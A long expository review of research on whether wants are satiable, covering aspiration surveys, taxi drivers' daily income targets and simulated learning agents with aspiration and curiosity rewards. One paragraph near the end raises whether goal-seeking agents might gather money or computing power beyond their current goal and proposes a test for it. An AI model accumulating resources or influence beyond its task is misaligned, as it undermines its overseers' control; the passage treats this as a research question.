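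A limited want doesn't make someone satiable unless she can reach the limit. A person who earns $40,000 a year and wants $10 million and no more will almost certainly fall short all her life. She might work just as hard as someone whose wants have no limit.

### Ten goods and the life people would like

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes how some economists responded to Bain and Bongiorno's 2022 paper by saying that it overlooked evidence from the economist Richard Easterlin. Easterlin had argued that new wants replace satisfied ones, so that as people's incomes rise, they still want about two more goods than they have.

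Easterlin's data came from American surveys by the Roper organisation. *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction* (Plagnol and Easterlin, 2008) describes how interviewers handed people a card listing about 25 things and asked which belonged to "the good life", meaning the life they would like to have. The interviewers then asked which of those things they already had. Easterlin concentrated on ten expensive goods, including a home, a car, travel abroad, a swimming pool and a vacation home. A person's shortfall was the number of goods she wanted but didn't have.

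In one analysis, Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, compared answers from 1978 with answers that people of the same generation gave in 1994.

| Born | Schooling | Increase in goods wanted | Increase in goods owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | More than 12 years | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1950–64 | 12 years or less | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1935–49 | More than 12 years | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1935–49 | 12 years or less | 0.9 | 0.4 |

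Wants rose almost as much as possessions in the younger generation, and more than possessions in the older one. One would expect this if people's baselines followed what they owned. Easterlin compared the rise in wants to an experiment in which people tossed rings at a peg and chose how far away to stand. As they got better, they tended to move further back.

But wants were only weakly related to income. By 1994 the correlation between a person's income and the number of goods she wanted was 0.08 in the younger generation and 0.14 in the older one. Even in the older generation, income accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Each figure came from only a few hundred people.

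Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the surveys using all 11,865 respondents over 16 years and their reported incomes. (Bain dates the surveys from 1975 to 1991, but Easterlin's 2001 paper compares surveys from 1978 and 1994, and his paper with Plagnol uses nine surveys from 1978 to 2003.) About a third of people had no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain says that Easterlin's studies selected age groups from particular years without a clear reason, sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, and treated some statistically insignificant results as significant.

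Easterlin followed generations because people who grew up in the Depression may want different things from people who grew up in prosperity, whatever their age. He grouped people by education because, unlike income, it usually stays the same through adult life.

The finding that richer people have fewer unfulfilled wants doesn't refute Easterlin either, because his theory predicts it. He thought that young people start out wanting much the same things, and that those who earn more can afford more of them. In a 1976 survey, American high school seniors rated how important it would be to have each of twelve goods. Those who planned to attend a four-year college and those who did not both rated an average of 4.5 goods as quite or extremely important. In Easterlin's theory, people's wants start to grow with their incomes later in life. Comparing rich and poor people in the same year can't show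 whether a person has fewer unfulfilled wants as she gets richer.

The third of people with no unfulfilled wants are stronger evidence against the claim that everybody always wants more, but the list contained only ten goods. Someone who owned an old car and longed for a better one would count as having what she wanted, and someone who owned all ten goods couldn't have a shortfall.

Reviewers objected to the new analysis because the list was limited. Bain replied that this was a double standard, since journals had published Easterlin's results using the same list. He is right that the same standard should apply to both, but by that standard the list is only weak evidence for or against Easterlin.

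Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader survey questions, which partly avoid the problem. Only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which Bain connects with cuts to public services that left people more dependent on their own money. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but many other things changed in those years and could also have contributed.

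Bain and Bongiorno posted the re-analysis as a preprint in the online archive EconStor. Bain reports that editors and reviewers resisted publishing it, mainly on the grounds that overturning a founding principle of economics would require very strong evidence. He answers that when he and Bongiorno asked them for the evidence supporting the principle, none of them supplied it.

### Why economists assume that more is better

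One journal editor, an economics professor, gave Bain a different reason for rejecting the paper. He wrote that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". Non-satiation is the assumption that people always prefer more to less. Bain concludes that textbook authors are therefore lying to students.

A more charitable explanation is that economists need the assumption for their models and don't intend it as a complete description of people. Pettini (2014), in *Beyond Non-Satiation*, criticises the assumption but explains why it is useful. Economists try to infer what people prefer from what they buy. That is much harder if people have had enough, because they may then leave money unspent or not care which goods they get. Non-satiation also helps to prove Walras's law, that the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what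 they have to sell. If some people didn't spend all their money, the two totals could differ.

Both purposes require only that people want somewhat more than they can afford. Someone with $50,000 who wants $10 million easily meets that condition. The lottery study therefore poses little problem for most economic models, but it contradicts textbooks that explain scarcity by saying wants are unlimited. Goods would be scarce even if wants were limited, as long as people wanted more than was available.

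Some economists do defend a stronger claim. According to Pettini, the early theorists of marginal utility thought that people could satisfy any single need but that a new one would always take its place. *Exploring Post-Scarcity*, from the British research institute NIESR, similarly predicts that if machines did most of the work, people probably wouldn't reach a hard limit to their wants and would use their extra leisure to consume more services.

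John Maynard Keynes took a position between these views in an essay from the early 1930s. He thought that people could satisfy the needs that don't depend on what others have, perhaps quite soon. But he allowed that the desire to be superior to others might be insatiable, because it rises with the general level of wealth. Bain and Bongiorno's results fit this distinction fairly well, since the people who chose $100 billion cared more about power and success than others did.

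There is also some evidence that more money continues to be good for people. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) compared people within countries and rich countries with poor ones, and found no income above which well-being stopped rising. But Easterlin (2003), in *Explaining happiness*, questioned economists' inference from people's choices that more is better. He thought that people keep wanting more even though higher incomes do not make them lastingly happier.

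### Limits that move

A person who says a certain sum would be enough may change her mind once she has it. Suppose two women each earn $40,000 and say that $44,000 would be enough. For Anna, as in the earlier example of rising aspirations, enough is always $20,000 plus 60% of what she earns. For Beth, it is always 10% more than she earns. Each then gets a raise to $44,000, and an interviewer asks her again how much would be enough.

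| Interview | What Anna says would be enough | What Beth says would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| First | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Second | $46,400 | $48,400 |
| Third | $47,840 | $53,240 |
| Fourth | $48,704 | $58,564 |

Anna's answers approach $50,000 and never exceed it, while Beth's rise indefinitely. They give the same answer at the first interview, and both may be sincere. If Beth doesn't foresee how her baseline will move, she will sincerely name a limit every time. Researchers who interview people only once would count her as someone with limited wants.

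Some evidence suggests that people raise their stated limits as they get richer. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), which shares its title with Keynes's essay, cites a 2005 survey of wealthy people by PNC Advisors. The median amount people said they needed was $2.4 million among those with between $500,000 and $1 million, $10.4 million among those with at least $5 million, and $18.1 million among those with at least $10 million. The richest group already had as much as most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants said they wanted, but still said they needed more. However, the survey compared different people at different levels of wealth, and people who wanted $18 million from the start may be more likely to end up with $10 million.

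Easterlin also mentions research by Lee Rainwater on how much income Americans thought they needed to get along. Between 1950 and 1986, that amount rose in the same proportion as income per person. This is good evidence that a whole society's standards can rise with its income. But it doesn't show that people always felt short of money, because an amount that stayed at 70% of average income would also rise in proportion to it.

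The lottery study gives some evidence that people don't simply name a sum somewhat above what they already have. If they did, people in richer countries and higher social classes would probably have chosen the top prize, $100 billion, more often, and they didn't. This is stronger evidence about the minority who chose that prize than about everyone else, because the prizes were so far apart that someone whose ideal had doubled from $5 million to $10 million might have chosen the same one both times.

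Asking people whether their wants have changed would probably not settle the matter, because they may not remember. Easterlin cites a study by Gregory Markus in which people whose political attitudes had changed tended to say they had always held their current ones. He thinks the same happens with material wants. In surveys that Hadley Cantril conducted in 14 countries, people typically believed they had become happier over the past five years and would be happier still in another five. American surveys over 26 years found the same optimism, while average happiness stayed flat. Easterlin argues that this happens because people judge both their past and their future income by what they want today.

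Researchers would therefore have to interview the same people repeatedly as their incomes changed. The Roper surveys questioned a new sample each time, so they can show only how the average changed, as Plagnol and Easterlin acknowledge. An average shortfall of two goods might stay constant because everyone's wants kept pace with their possessions, or because half the people came closer to having enough while the other half fell further behind.

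Researchers could interview people repeatedly to measure how much a person's stated limit rises with each extra dollar she earns. Anna's rises by 60 cents and Beth's by $1.10. They could also ask people to predict their next answer. If Beth said at the first interview that she would want $48,400 once she had $44,000, her answer would show that she is not naive about how her wants will grow and that $44,000 is not her limit.

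## Taxi drivers and daily earnings targets

Another way to learn how much is enough for people is to watch when they stop working. New York taxi drivers are good subjects because they largely choose their own hours. A driver typically leases a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, keeps the fares and goes home when he likes.

A driver who wants both money and free time should work longest on the days when an hour of driving pays best. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, reported that drivers tended to work fewer hours on those days. They proposed that a driver aims for a certain income each day and stops once he has it. Such a driver would be satiable within a day, though he would start the next day with a new target.

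### Why a target might stop a driver

The explanation relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes against a baseline and are loss averse, meaning that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also show diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated these values:

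value of gaining g = g^0.88

value of losing g = −2.25 × g^0.88

A gain of $100 is worth about 58, and a loss of $100 about −129. A second $100 gain adds only 48. Value keeps rising with gains, so a driver who has reached his target would still like more money. But each extra dollar is worth much less to him than it was just below the target, and earning more may no longer be worth the effort.

Suppose a driver aims for $280 a day, and each dollar below the target counts twice as much as a dollar above it. (The example leaves out diminishing sensitivity.) The effort of driving costs him the equivalent of $5.50 in the first hour, rising by $5.50 each hour. If he makes $35 an hour, the eighth hour is worth $70 to him because he is still short of his target, while the effort costs $44, so he works it and reaches $280. The ninth hour would be worth only $35 and cost $49.50, so he goes home.

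| Pay per hour | Hours with a $280 target | Income with the target | Hours if every dollar counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7 | $140 | 3 |
| $28 | 10 | $280 | 5 |
| $35 | 8 | $280 | 6 |
| $40 | 7 | $280 | 7 |
| $60 | 10 | $600 | 10 |

Between $28 and $40 an hour, the driver works less as his pay rises. His elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1% change in pay, is −1 in this range. At $20 an hour he quits before reaching the target, and at $60 driving pays so well that he continues past it. He therefore stops at the target only if pay is fairly close to normal.

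The target also costs him money. Over a day at $28 an hour and a day at $40, he works 17 hours in total and earns $560. If he worked 7 hours on the slow day and 10 on the good one, he would earn $596.

The last column shows that a target can make someone work more. On the $28 day, loss aversion keeps a driver with a target working twice as long as one without. The example simplifies a model from economist Henry Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014). In his model, a target makes each dollar above it worth less, so it can also lead a driver to stop earlier on a good day.

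### The early evidence

Camerer and colleagues used three samples from 1988 to 1994, with 1,826 shifts in all. In the two larger samples, their main estimates of the elasticity ranged from about −0.9 to −1.3, close to what a fixed target predicts. In the smallest, which had only 70 shifts, the estimates were near zero. Inexperienced drivers had an average elasticity of about −1.

Errors in the records can produce a negative elasticity by themselves. Researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. If a driver's trip sheet overstates his hours, his day looks longer and his hourly pay lower than they really were. Camerer and colleagues dealt with this by estimating hourly pay from other drivers' earnings on the same day. But Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, point out that this does not remove influences that affect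 all drivers at once. On an unpleasant day, for example, many drivers might go home early and the rest would find passengers more easily, so pay would be high and shifts short even if nobody had a target.

Farber instead studied whether each driver continued or stopped after every trip. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he argued that the hours a driver has worked should matter much more than the money he has made, unless temporary changes in earnings have unusually large effects, and his data supported this. Thakral and Tô calculate that his estimates imply a driver with 10% more income was only 1.2% more likely to stop, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber allowed each driver to have a target that researchers couldn't observe. He found some sign of one, but it varied substantially from day to day, and most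 shifts ended before the driver reached it.

Drivers could still have earnings targets even if those targets vary from day to day. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to get. A driver who knows that Fridays pay $40 an hour might set out expecting to make $400. In the example above, he would then work 10 hours instead of 7. On this theory, drivers work longer on days they expect to be good, and might go home early only when a day turns out better than they expected.

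Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng tested this idea on Farber's data in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011). They assumed each driver had a target for hours as well as one for income, and used his other shifts to estimate how much he expected to work and earn. They concluded that the data supported the theory, with a dollar short of the income target counting about twice as much as a dollar above it. The hours target makes this conclusion harder to interpret, because a driver who expects to work eight hours may have arranged to be home for dinner, and would stop then without feeling any loss.

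### Five million shifts

The argument changed when New York's cabs began recording every trip electronically. Farber obtained the complete records for 2009 to 2013 and analysed a random sample of 8,802 drivers and about 5 million shifts. Like Camerer and colleagues, he used other drivers' pay to correct for errors, but he found an elasticity of about 0.59, meaning that drivers worked roughly 6% longer when pay was 10% higher. The elasticity was 0.63 for night shifts and 0.37 for day shifts, which drivers often can't extend because someone else is waiting for the cab.

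This result is hard to explain if targets matter much. About seven-eighths of the variation in hourly pay was predictable from factors such as the hour and the day of the week, so on Kőszegi and Rabin's theory only the remaining eighth could lead drivers to work to a target. Farber calculated that even if losses count only one and a half times as much as gains, drivers should work to a target whenever pay is between about 14% below and 13% above what they expected. Pay was in that range on about 98% of days. Yet on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations, the elasticity was still 0.38.

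Farber also tested the popular explanation that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers make money faster, reach their targets sooner and stop work. Cabs carried passengers for 4.8% more of the time when it rained, but they covered less distance, and hourly earnings were no higher. There were still about 7% fewer cabs on the street, and Farber's explanation is that driving in the rain is unpleasant.

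Drivers differ, however. According to Thakral and Tô, the published version of Farber's study found negative elasticities for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers. Farber emphasised that few were strongly negative. New drivers with lower elasticities were also more likely to quit, while those who stayed soon learned to work longer when pay was good. If some drivers begin with a daily target, experience seems to weaken it. Farber also wrote in the published abstract that the chance of stopping depended strongly on hours worked and at best weakly on income.

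### A target that moves during the shift

Thakral and Tô suspected that the effect of income looked weak because earlier studies had added up all the money a driver made in a day. They used records of more than 170 million trips in 2013 to test whether it mattered when the money came in. The table shows how an extra 10% of the day's income, about $26, changed a driver's chance of stopping after eight and a half hours.

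| When the extra $26 came in | Increase in the chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Spread over the shift | 3% |
| Hours 1 to 4 | About 0 to 1% |
| Hour 5 | 4% |
| Hour 6 | 5% |
| Hour 7 | 8% |
| Hour 8 | 10% |

These are relative changes. About 13.2% of drivers who finished a trip at that point stopped anyway, and earning an extra $26 in the eighth hour raised this to about 14.5%. Working another ten minutes raised the chance of stopping by more than 7%, so time mattered much more than money.

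A fixed target can't explain this pattern, because $26 brings a driver equally close to $280 whether he earns it at breakfast or in mid-afternoon. Thakral and Tô explain it with a baseline that moves during the shift. They estimate that the target moves by about 40% of a surprise in earnings within an hour and about 90% within four hours. An unexpected $26 therefore puts a driver about $16 ahead of his target after an hour but less than $3 ahead after four hours, when it gives him almost no reason to go home. The adaptation rule is essentially the same as in the worked example, except that the target moves towards what the driver now expects to make that day. They also estimate that a dollar short of the target counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it.

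A target that adjusted faster would have even less effect. If it adjusted immediately to every surprise in his earnings, extra money would never put the driver ahead of it, and he would behave as if he had no target. In the taxi studies, drivers stop because the target adjusts slowly. Once a gain has raised the target, that gain no longer makes them more likely to stop.

Thakral and Tô considered several other explanations. To check whether drivers earned more in some hours by working harder and then stopped because they were tired, the researchers used only differences in earnings due to the speed of nearby traffic. The effect remained, although the estimates were less precise. High earnings also tended to continue, so a good hour did not signal that business was about to slow down. The effect was no larger among new drivers, and it was stronger among drivers who owned their cabs and so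 were unlikely to be short of cash.

Selection could still account for some of this pattern. A tired driver may go home early if the first few hours pay badly, but continue if they pay well. After eight hours, the drivers still working on a bad day would mostly be energetic ones, while those working on a good day would include some tired drivers, who are more likely to stop. High earnings would then go with a greater chance of stopping even if nobody had a target, and in some circumstances recent earnings would seem to matter most. Comparing each driver only with himself does not remove this problem, because his energy varies from day to day.

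### Ride-hailing and bicycle taxis

Newer studies of flexible work have found evidence both for and against earnings targets. *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, a study of a ride-hailing platform, found that better pay made drivers more likely to work and to work longer, but it also found signs of income targeting. In a Boston experiment that reduced or removed the fee Uber takes from drivers, a 10% rise in hourly pay increased the hours they drove for Uber by roughly 12%, whereas drivers with a fixed earnings target would have driven fewer hours.

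The clearest sign of a target comes from bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya. In *The Daily Grind*, Pascaline Dupas, Jonathan Robinson and Santiago Saavedra used drivers' daily logbooks and weekly surveys of how much cash they needed. Drivers worked more on days when they needed more, and their chance of quitting for the day jumped once they had earned that amount. But randomly chosen drivers who were given cash worked just as much, although a driver who wanted only to cover the day's expenses should have gone home sooner. The target seems to apply to what a driver earns, so he can have enough money for the day without having reached it.

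The evidence that drivers work to a fixed daily sum is now weak, at least for New York. There is better evidence for a mild version of targeting, in which an unexpectedly good hour makes a driver slightly more likely to go home. That evidence comes from a very large set of records, but researchers would need to change drivers' pay at random during a shift to rule out selection. A windfall in the morning would not be enough, as Thakral and Tô note, because the driver could have raised the target to include it before deciding when to stop.

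### A new target every day

A driver with a strict daily target still has a reason to go out again the next day, because the target resets. Suppose he stops at exactly $280, five days a week for 48 weeks a year. Over 30 years he reaches his target 7,200 times and takes in about $2 million in fares. He is satiable over a day but, if nothing else changes, insatiable over his working life. Thakral and Tô found no significant relationship between a driver's earnings on one day and his chance of stopping on the next, which suggests that actual drivers also start afresh each day.

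A daily earnings target returns each day, as hunger does, but an animal needs about the same amount of food tomorrow, while a driver who expects to earn more may aim for more. Farber cites a study by Orley Ashenfelter, Kirk Doran and Bruce Schaller of two lasting fare increases in New York, in 1996 and 2004. They estimated an elasticity of −0.2, meaning that drivers whose hourly pay rose by 10% would work about 2% less and earn about 8% more. Drivers aiming for a fixed daily sum would instead cut their hours by about 9% and earn no more. Like the Swedish lottery winners, the New York drivers used a little of the gain to work less and kept most of it as money. Their targets may have risen with fares, or they may never have had targets.

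A driver who wanted to earn $2 million over his whole career might also drive for 30 years, but he would then have a reason to stop for good, unlike a driver who wants $280 a day. Records of single shifts could hardly distinguish the two, because on any given morning both are still far from $2 million.

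## Simulated learners rewarded for beating expectations

Researchers can set or remove a program's target, which they can't do with a taxi driver's. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave simulated agents different baselines and measured how much food each one found.

Like Rayo and Becker, they distinguished what a designer wants from what drives the agent. The designer, which could be evolution or an engineer, wants the agent to collect as much task reward as possible over its life. The agent learns from a separate, internal reward, and the designer can pick whichever internal reward makes the agent most successful. Dubey and colleagues considered weighted sums of three terms:

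internal reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward from the latest step, Q is the agent's current estimate of its action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level. Each weight lies between 0 and 1. The second term compares the reward with Q, a baseline that changes as the agent learns. The third compares it with ρ, which the designer sets and which stays fixed.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every situation. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. All estimates started at zero, and the discount factor was 0.99.

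### Looking for food in a grid

Each agent moved through a 7×7 grid divided by walls. It started in the bottom left, and the food was in the top right, about 12 steps away by the best route. Each step on the food was worth 1, each step on a poisoned square −1, and any other step 0. A few squares were traps that the agent could hardly leave.

In the simplest task, the agent could stay on the food for the rest of its life, so it needed to find the food only once. In the second task, the program moved the agent to a random square whenever it reached the food, so it had to learn the way to the food from everywhere. In the third, the agent could stay on the food, but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The fourth was like the second, but in a 13×13 grid where food was about twice as far away. The table shows the average task reward collected by the best agent of each type.

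| Task | Steps | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the food once | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Find it again and again | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid | 12,500 | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

"Comparison" means comparison with the aspiration level, which is a fixed baseline. In the second task, an agent with only this baseline collected about twice as much food as an agent rewarded for the food itself. The moving baseline made almost no difference in that task, although it helped when the food moved or was hard to find.

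### Why a fixed aspiration helps

Dubey and colleagues explain the advantage with a row of four squares. The agent starts on the first, and the food is on the fourth. An agent rewarded only for reaching the food gets 0 on every other square, so its value estimates stay at zero. On the second square it is as likely to go back as to go on, and it reaches the food only by luck.

With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 on the first square, so its estimate for that square falls below zero. The second square, which it has not visited, still has an estimate of zero, so the agent moves there. It gets −0.95 again and continues to the third square and then the fourth. On the food it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and it stays there because this is its first positive reward.

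The aspiration level makes the agent explore without changing its ultimate goal. If the task has no end, subtracting the same number from every reward is a case of the reward shaping that Wiewiora studied, with the same potential everywhere. The agent therefore makes exactly the same choices as one that is rewarded only for the task but starts with all its estimates higher by ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 for an aspiration level of 0.9. Staying on the food forever is worth 100, so this second agent starts by assuming that every square it hasn't tried is almost as good as food.

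Dubey and colleagues tested agents with high starting estimates and reported that these estimates did not fully account for the benefit of comparison. But if the aspiration level is fixed and the agents are otherwise identical, learning by comparison is algebraically the same as learning from starting estimates that match the aspiration level. The starting estimates they used may not have matched it.

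This also explains why the aspiration level has to be about right. If it is too low, the agent settles for too little. With a level of −0.1, an empty square gives an internal reward of 0.1, so the agent may keep wandering through empty squares and never find the food. If the level is too high, every outcome falls far below it, including food, and the agent takes a long time to learn which outcomes fall less short than others.

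### When the world changes

If the food disappears after an agent has been sitting on it for a long time, the agent has to lower its estimate for that square before it will search elsewhere. With the settings in Dubey and colleagues' four-square example, the estimate while the food is there settles at 100 for the agent rewarded only for the task, 5 for the comparison agent, and 1.04 for the agent with both baselines.

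The learning rule determines how quickly each agent gives up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the task-reward agent would need almost 700 steps on the empty square to halve its estimate. The comparison agent would need about 50 steps to reduce its estimate to zero, and the agent with both baselines would need only 7. In the example, the food moved at step 50, and the task-reward agent had still not found it at step 100.

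In these simulations, the moving baseline works differently from the fixed one, making the agent less patient and quicker to change its mind without making it want more food. Rearranging the learning rule shows that an agent with a weight of w₂ on expectation learns exactly like one without that term but with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) and a learning rate 1 + w₂ times as high. When the food changed place, the most successful expectation-only agent had a weight of 0.9, which lowers its effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.52.

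In the large grid, the comparison agent sometimes developed an aversion to the food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a version where the program always returned the agent to the start after it ate. Every return brought another disappointment, so the agent's estimate for the starting squares kept falling. Eventually it began to avoid eating because eating led back there. From the square just left of the food, one such agent took three steps to reach it instead of one.

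Adding the moving baseline largely prevented this. Once the agent expected little from the starting squares, getting nothing there was less disappointing. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped, raising the average from 132 to 145. The aversion should wear off even without these changes, because a fixed aspiration level doesn't change which behaviour is best. In a four-square version with the aspiration level deliberately set too high, the agent's choices had gone wrong by step 60 but were right again by step 100.

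### Rising aspirations and similar options

To study aspiration levels that change over time, Dubey and colleagues used a simpler task with ten slot machines. The agent chose a machine to play 5,000 times and had to discover which one paid the most on average. Each machine's payouts varied randomly around its average.

| Machines | Task reward only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
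| Averages spread widely below the best | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| All averages close to the best | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Averages drift all the time | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

In the second row, the ten machines were so similar that it hardly mattered which one the agent chose. Aspirations didn't help it choose better, but they lowered its internal reward on every pull. With an aspiration level of 3.5 and machines that paid about 1, that reward was roughly −2.5. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

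The results on the drifting machines come closest to the insatiable reading. The best strategy was to start with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raise it by 0.005 at every step, reaching about 26.5 by the end, although the average payout was only about 7. The agent that used it earned more than the others while its internal reward kept falling.

However, the agent's aspirations rose on a schedule the designers set, regardless of what it had won. The schedule works because the agent last judged a neglected machine by a lower standard, so that machine looks better than it should and the agent tries it again. This is useful when any machine may have become the best since the agent last tried it. When the machines changed only once, halfway through, a rising aspiration level did no better than a fixed one.

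An agent can also explore well without aspirations. In the first row's task, Dubey and colleagues included a standard method that adds a bonus to each machine's estimate, with larger bonuses for machines the agent has tried less often. This method earned 4,876, more than any of the agents with aspirations. It did worse than those agents after a sudden change, which it wasn't designed to handle.

### How much the designers contributed

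Dubey and colleagues searched for the best agent of each type. For the grid tasks, they tried 1,330 combinations of weights along with many aspiration levels, learning rates and rates of random movement, and compared the best agent of each type by its average over 100 grids. The comparison agents had an advantage because the researchers could fit their aspiration level to the task. The task-reward agent had no equivalent setting, since multiplying all its rewards by a weight doesn't affect its choices.

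The best aspiration level ranged from 0.9 in the first task to 0.05 in the second and 0.001 in the large grid. In the first two tasks, the best level was close to what the comparison agent earned per step, about 0.84 and 0.06. That agrees with Rayo and Becker's conclusion that an ideal baseline is a good forecast of what the agent will get if it chooses well. But with the slot machines, the best fixed level was 3.5 even when the best machine paid 1 on average, so a good forecast is not always the best baseline. An animal would have to learn or inherit its aspiration level, and the study doesn't model either process.

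The differences in the grid tasks are large, so the results are still meaningful despite the search. But because of the search, they show only how useful a well-chosen baseline can be and don't measure the usefulness of the baselines animals and people actually have.

Dubey and colleagues also treat internal reward as the agent's happiness. They suggest that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy, and that their results may help explain why people are trapped in endless wants. They acknowledge that this definition of happiness is very simple and doesn't clearly separate wanting from liking.

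Another problem is that agents can behave in the same way with very different amounts of happiness in this sense. An agent with no aspiration level but suitably high starting estimates would explore in the same way, and its internal reward would fall below zero only on poison. An agent therefore does not need to be unhappy to succeed, at least when the aspiration level is fixed.

The link to endless wants is also weak. In the first task, the comparison agent finds the food and then stays there, apart from occasional random moves. No square gives a reward above 1, so the simulation can't show whether the agent would leave to look for something better.

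### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman considers agents that choose their own goals. In his proposal, a goal is a state the agent tries to reach, such as the end of a maze, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for being there. He suggests that the agent should choose the goal with the largest expected prediction error, meaning the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect while pursuing that goal. If it chose goals by their value alone, it would keep choosing the nearest easy one.

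Suppose an agent tries a new maze, and ignore discounting. At the entrance it thinks it has a 10% chance of reaching the end. After one turn its estimate rises to 30%, and after another to 40%. Then it reaches the end and gets its reward of 1. The three prediction errors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and they add up to 0.9, the reward minus the first estimate. The estimates in between cancel, as in any telescoping sum. In general,

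expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

provided that the agent's estimates stay still while it adds up the errors. Once the agent has learned the maze, it estimates its chance at 100% from the start, so the sum is zero. Gershman calls such a goal "quenched". The agent has no reason to stay at the end of the maze or to walk the route again.

The table applies the formula to four goals, using invented numbers. The last column shows a variant of the proposal that combines expected prediction error with ordinary value, which here has a weight of one tenth.

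| Goal | True chance of success | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error | With some weight on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |
| A new maze it could learn | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| A dice game it can't get better at | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |
| A jump it thinks is easy | 20% | 60% | −0.40 | −0.34 |

The agent chooses the new maze. Once it has learned that maze, its estimate catches up with its true chance of success, and it looks for another goal. Any single goal can therefore satiate the agent, but it is insatiable overall because it keeps seeking new ones. It loses interest in a goal when its estimate becomes accurate, even if it still often fails, so the dice game interests it no more than the mastered maze does, although it loses that game half the time.

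Unlike hunger, the agent's interest in a mastered goal doesn't return unless the agent forgets what it learned or the goal becomes easier to reach than it had thought. The agent therefore needs a constant supply of new goals it can learn to reach, and in a small world it would run out. The pure version would then have no preference among goals, since all of them would have a value of zero. The combined version would go back to the most valuable goal it knew, because the mastered maze is still worth 0.10 to it. Whether this agent is insatiable thus depends partly on how much there is to learn.

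The proposal is also difficult to put into practice, because the agent has to predict that it will do better than it predicts. If it knew that its true chance in the new maze was 80%, it would not estimate it at 10%. An agent could do this without contradiction if it learned from experience that new mazes are usually easier than they look, while still having a low estimate for each one. Gershman mentions a 2025 algorithm by Parker and Sheppard that keeps a separate estimate of the expected errors for each action. But he acknowledges that his own framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that its performance with very large numbers of goals is unknown.

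Some of the best evidence that people choose goals like this comes from children. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall where some pencils were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most took an easy one. When the researchers suggested playing a game to get the pencil, children tended to jump for a high one. In a similar experiment, children told to fetch some stickers walked straight to them, while most of those told to play followed a spiral on the floor. Gershman's explanation is that children at play choose goals with less predictable results, which tell them more about their own abilities. But they may also jump because it's fun, even if they know exactly how high they can jump.

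Gershman also cites studies in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving. This preference fits his theory better than the idea that people choose whatever they are best at. The studies don't show that people permanently lose interest in a task once they master it, and many people play the same piano piece for decades.

Neither Gershman, who ran no simulations, nor Dubey and colleagues tested whether an agent would try to acquire resources or influence. In Dubey and colleagues' grids, an agent can't store food, buy tools or stop another agent from reaching the food first. An agent that moves from goal to goal might gather money or computing power for goals it could adopt later, or it might stop pursuing these resources once it had learned how to get them. Researchers could test this by adding something that is useless in itself but helps with many goals,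 such as a key that opens every door, and seeing whether the agent collects more keys than its current goal requires.

### Reward for learning progress

The idea of an agent that moves on once it has learned something is much older than Gershman's proposal. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an agent with two parts. One builds a model that predicts what the agent will observe. The other chooses actions and is rewarded by the amount the model improves. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), an earlier account of the theory, uses this curiosity reward to guide exploration even if the environment offers no reward.

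An agent rewarded for any prediction error may keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict the static. Rewarding improvement instead avoids this well-known trap. The agent then gets no reward from static once it has learned that the static is random, and none from what it already knows. According to *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010), it looks for things that its model "does not yet know but can easily learn".

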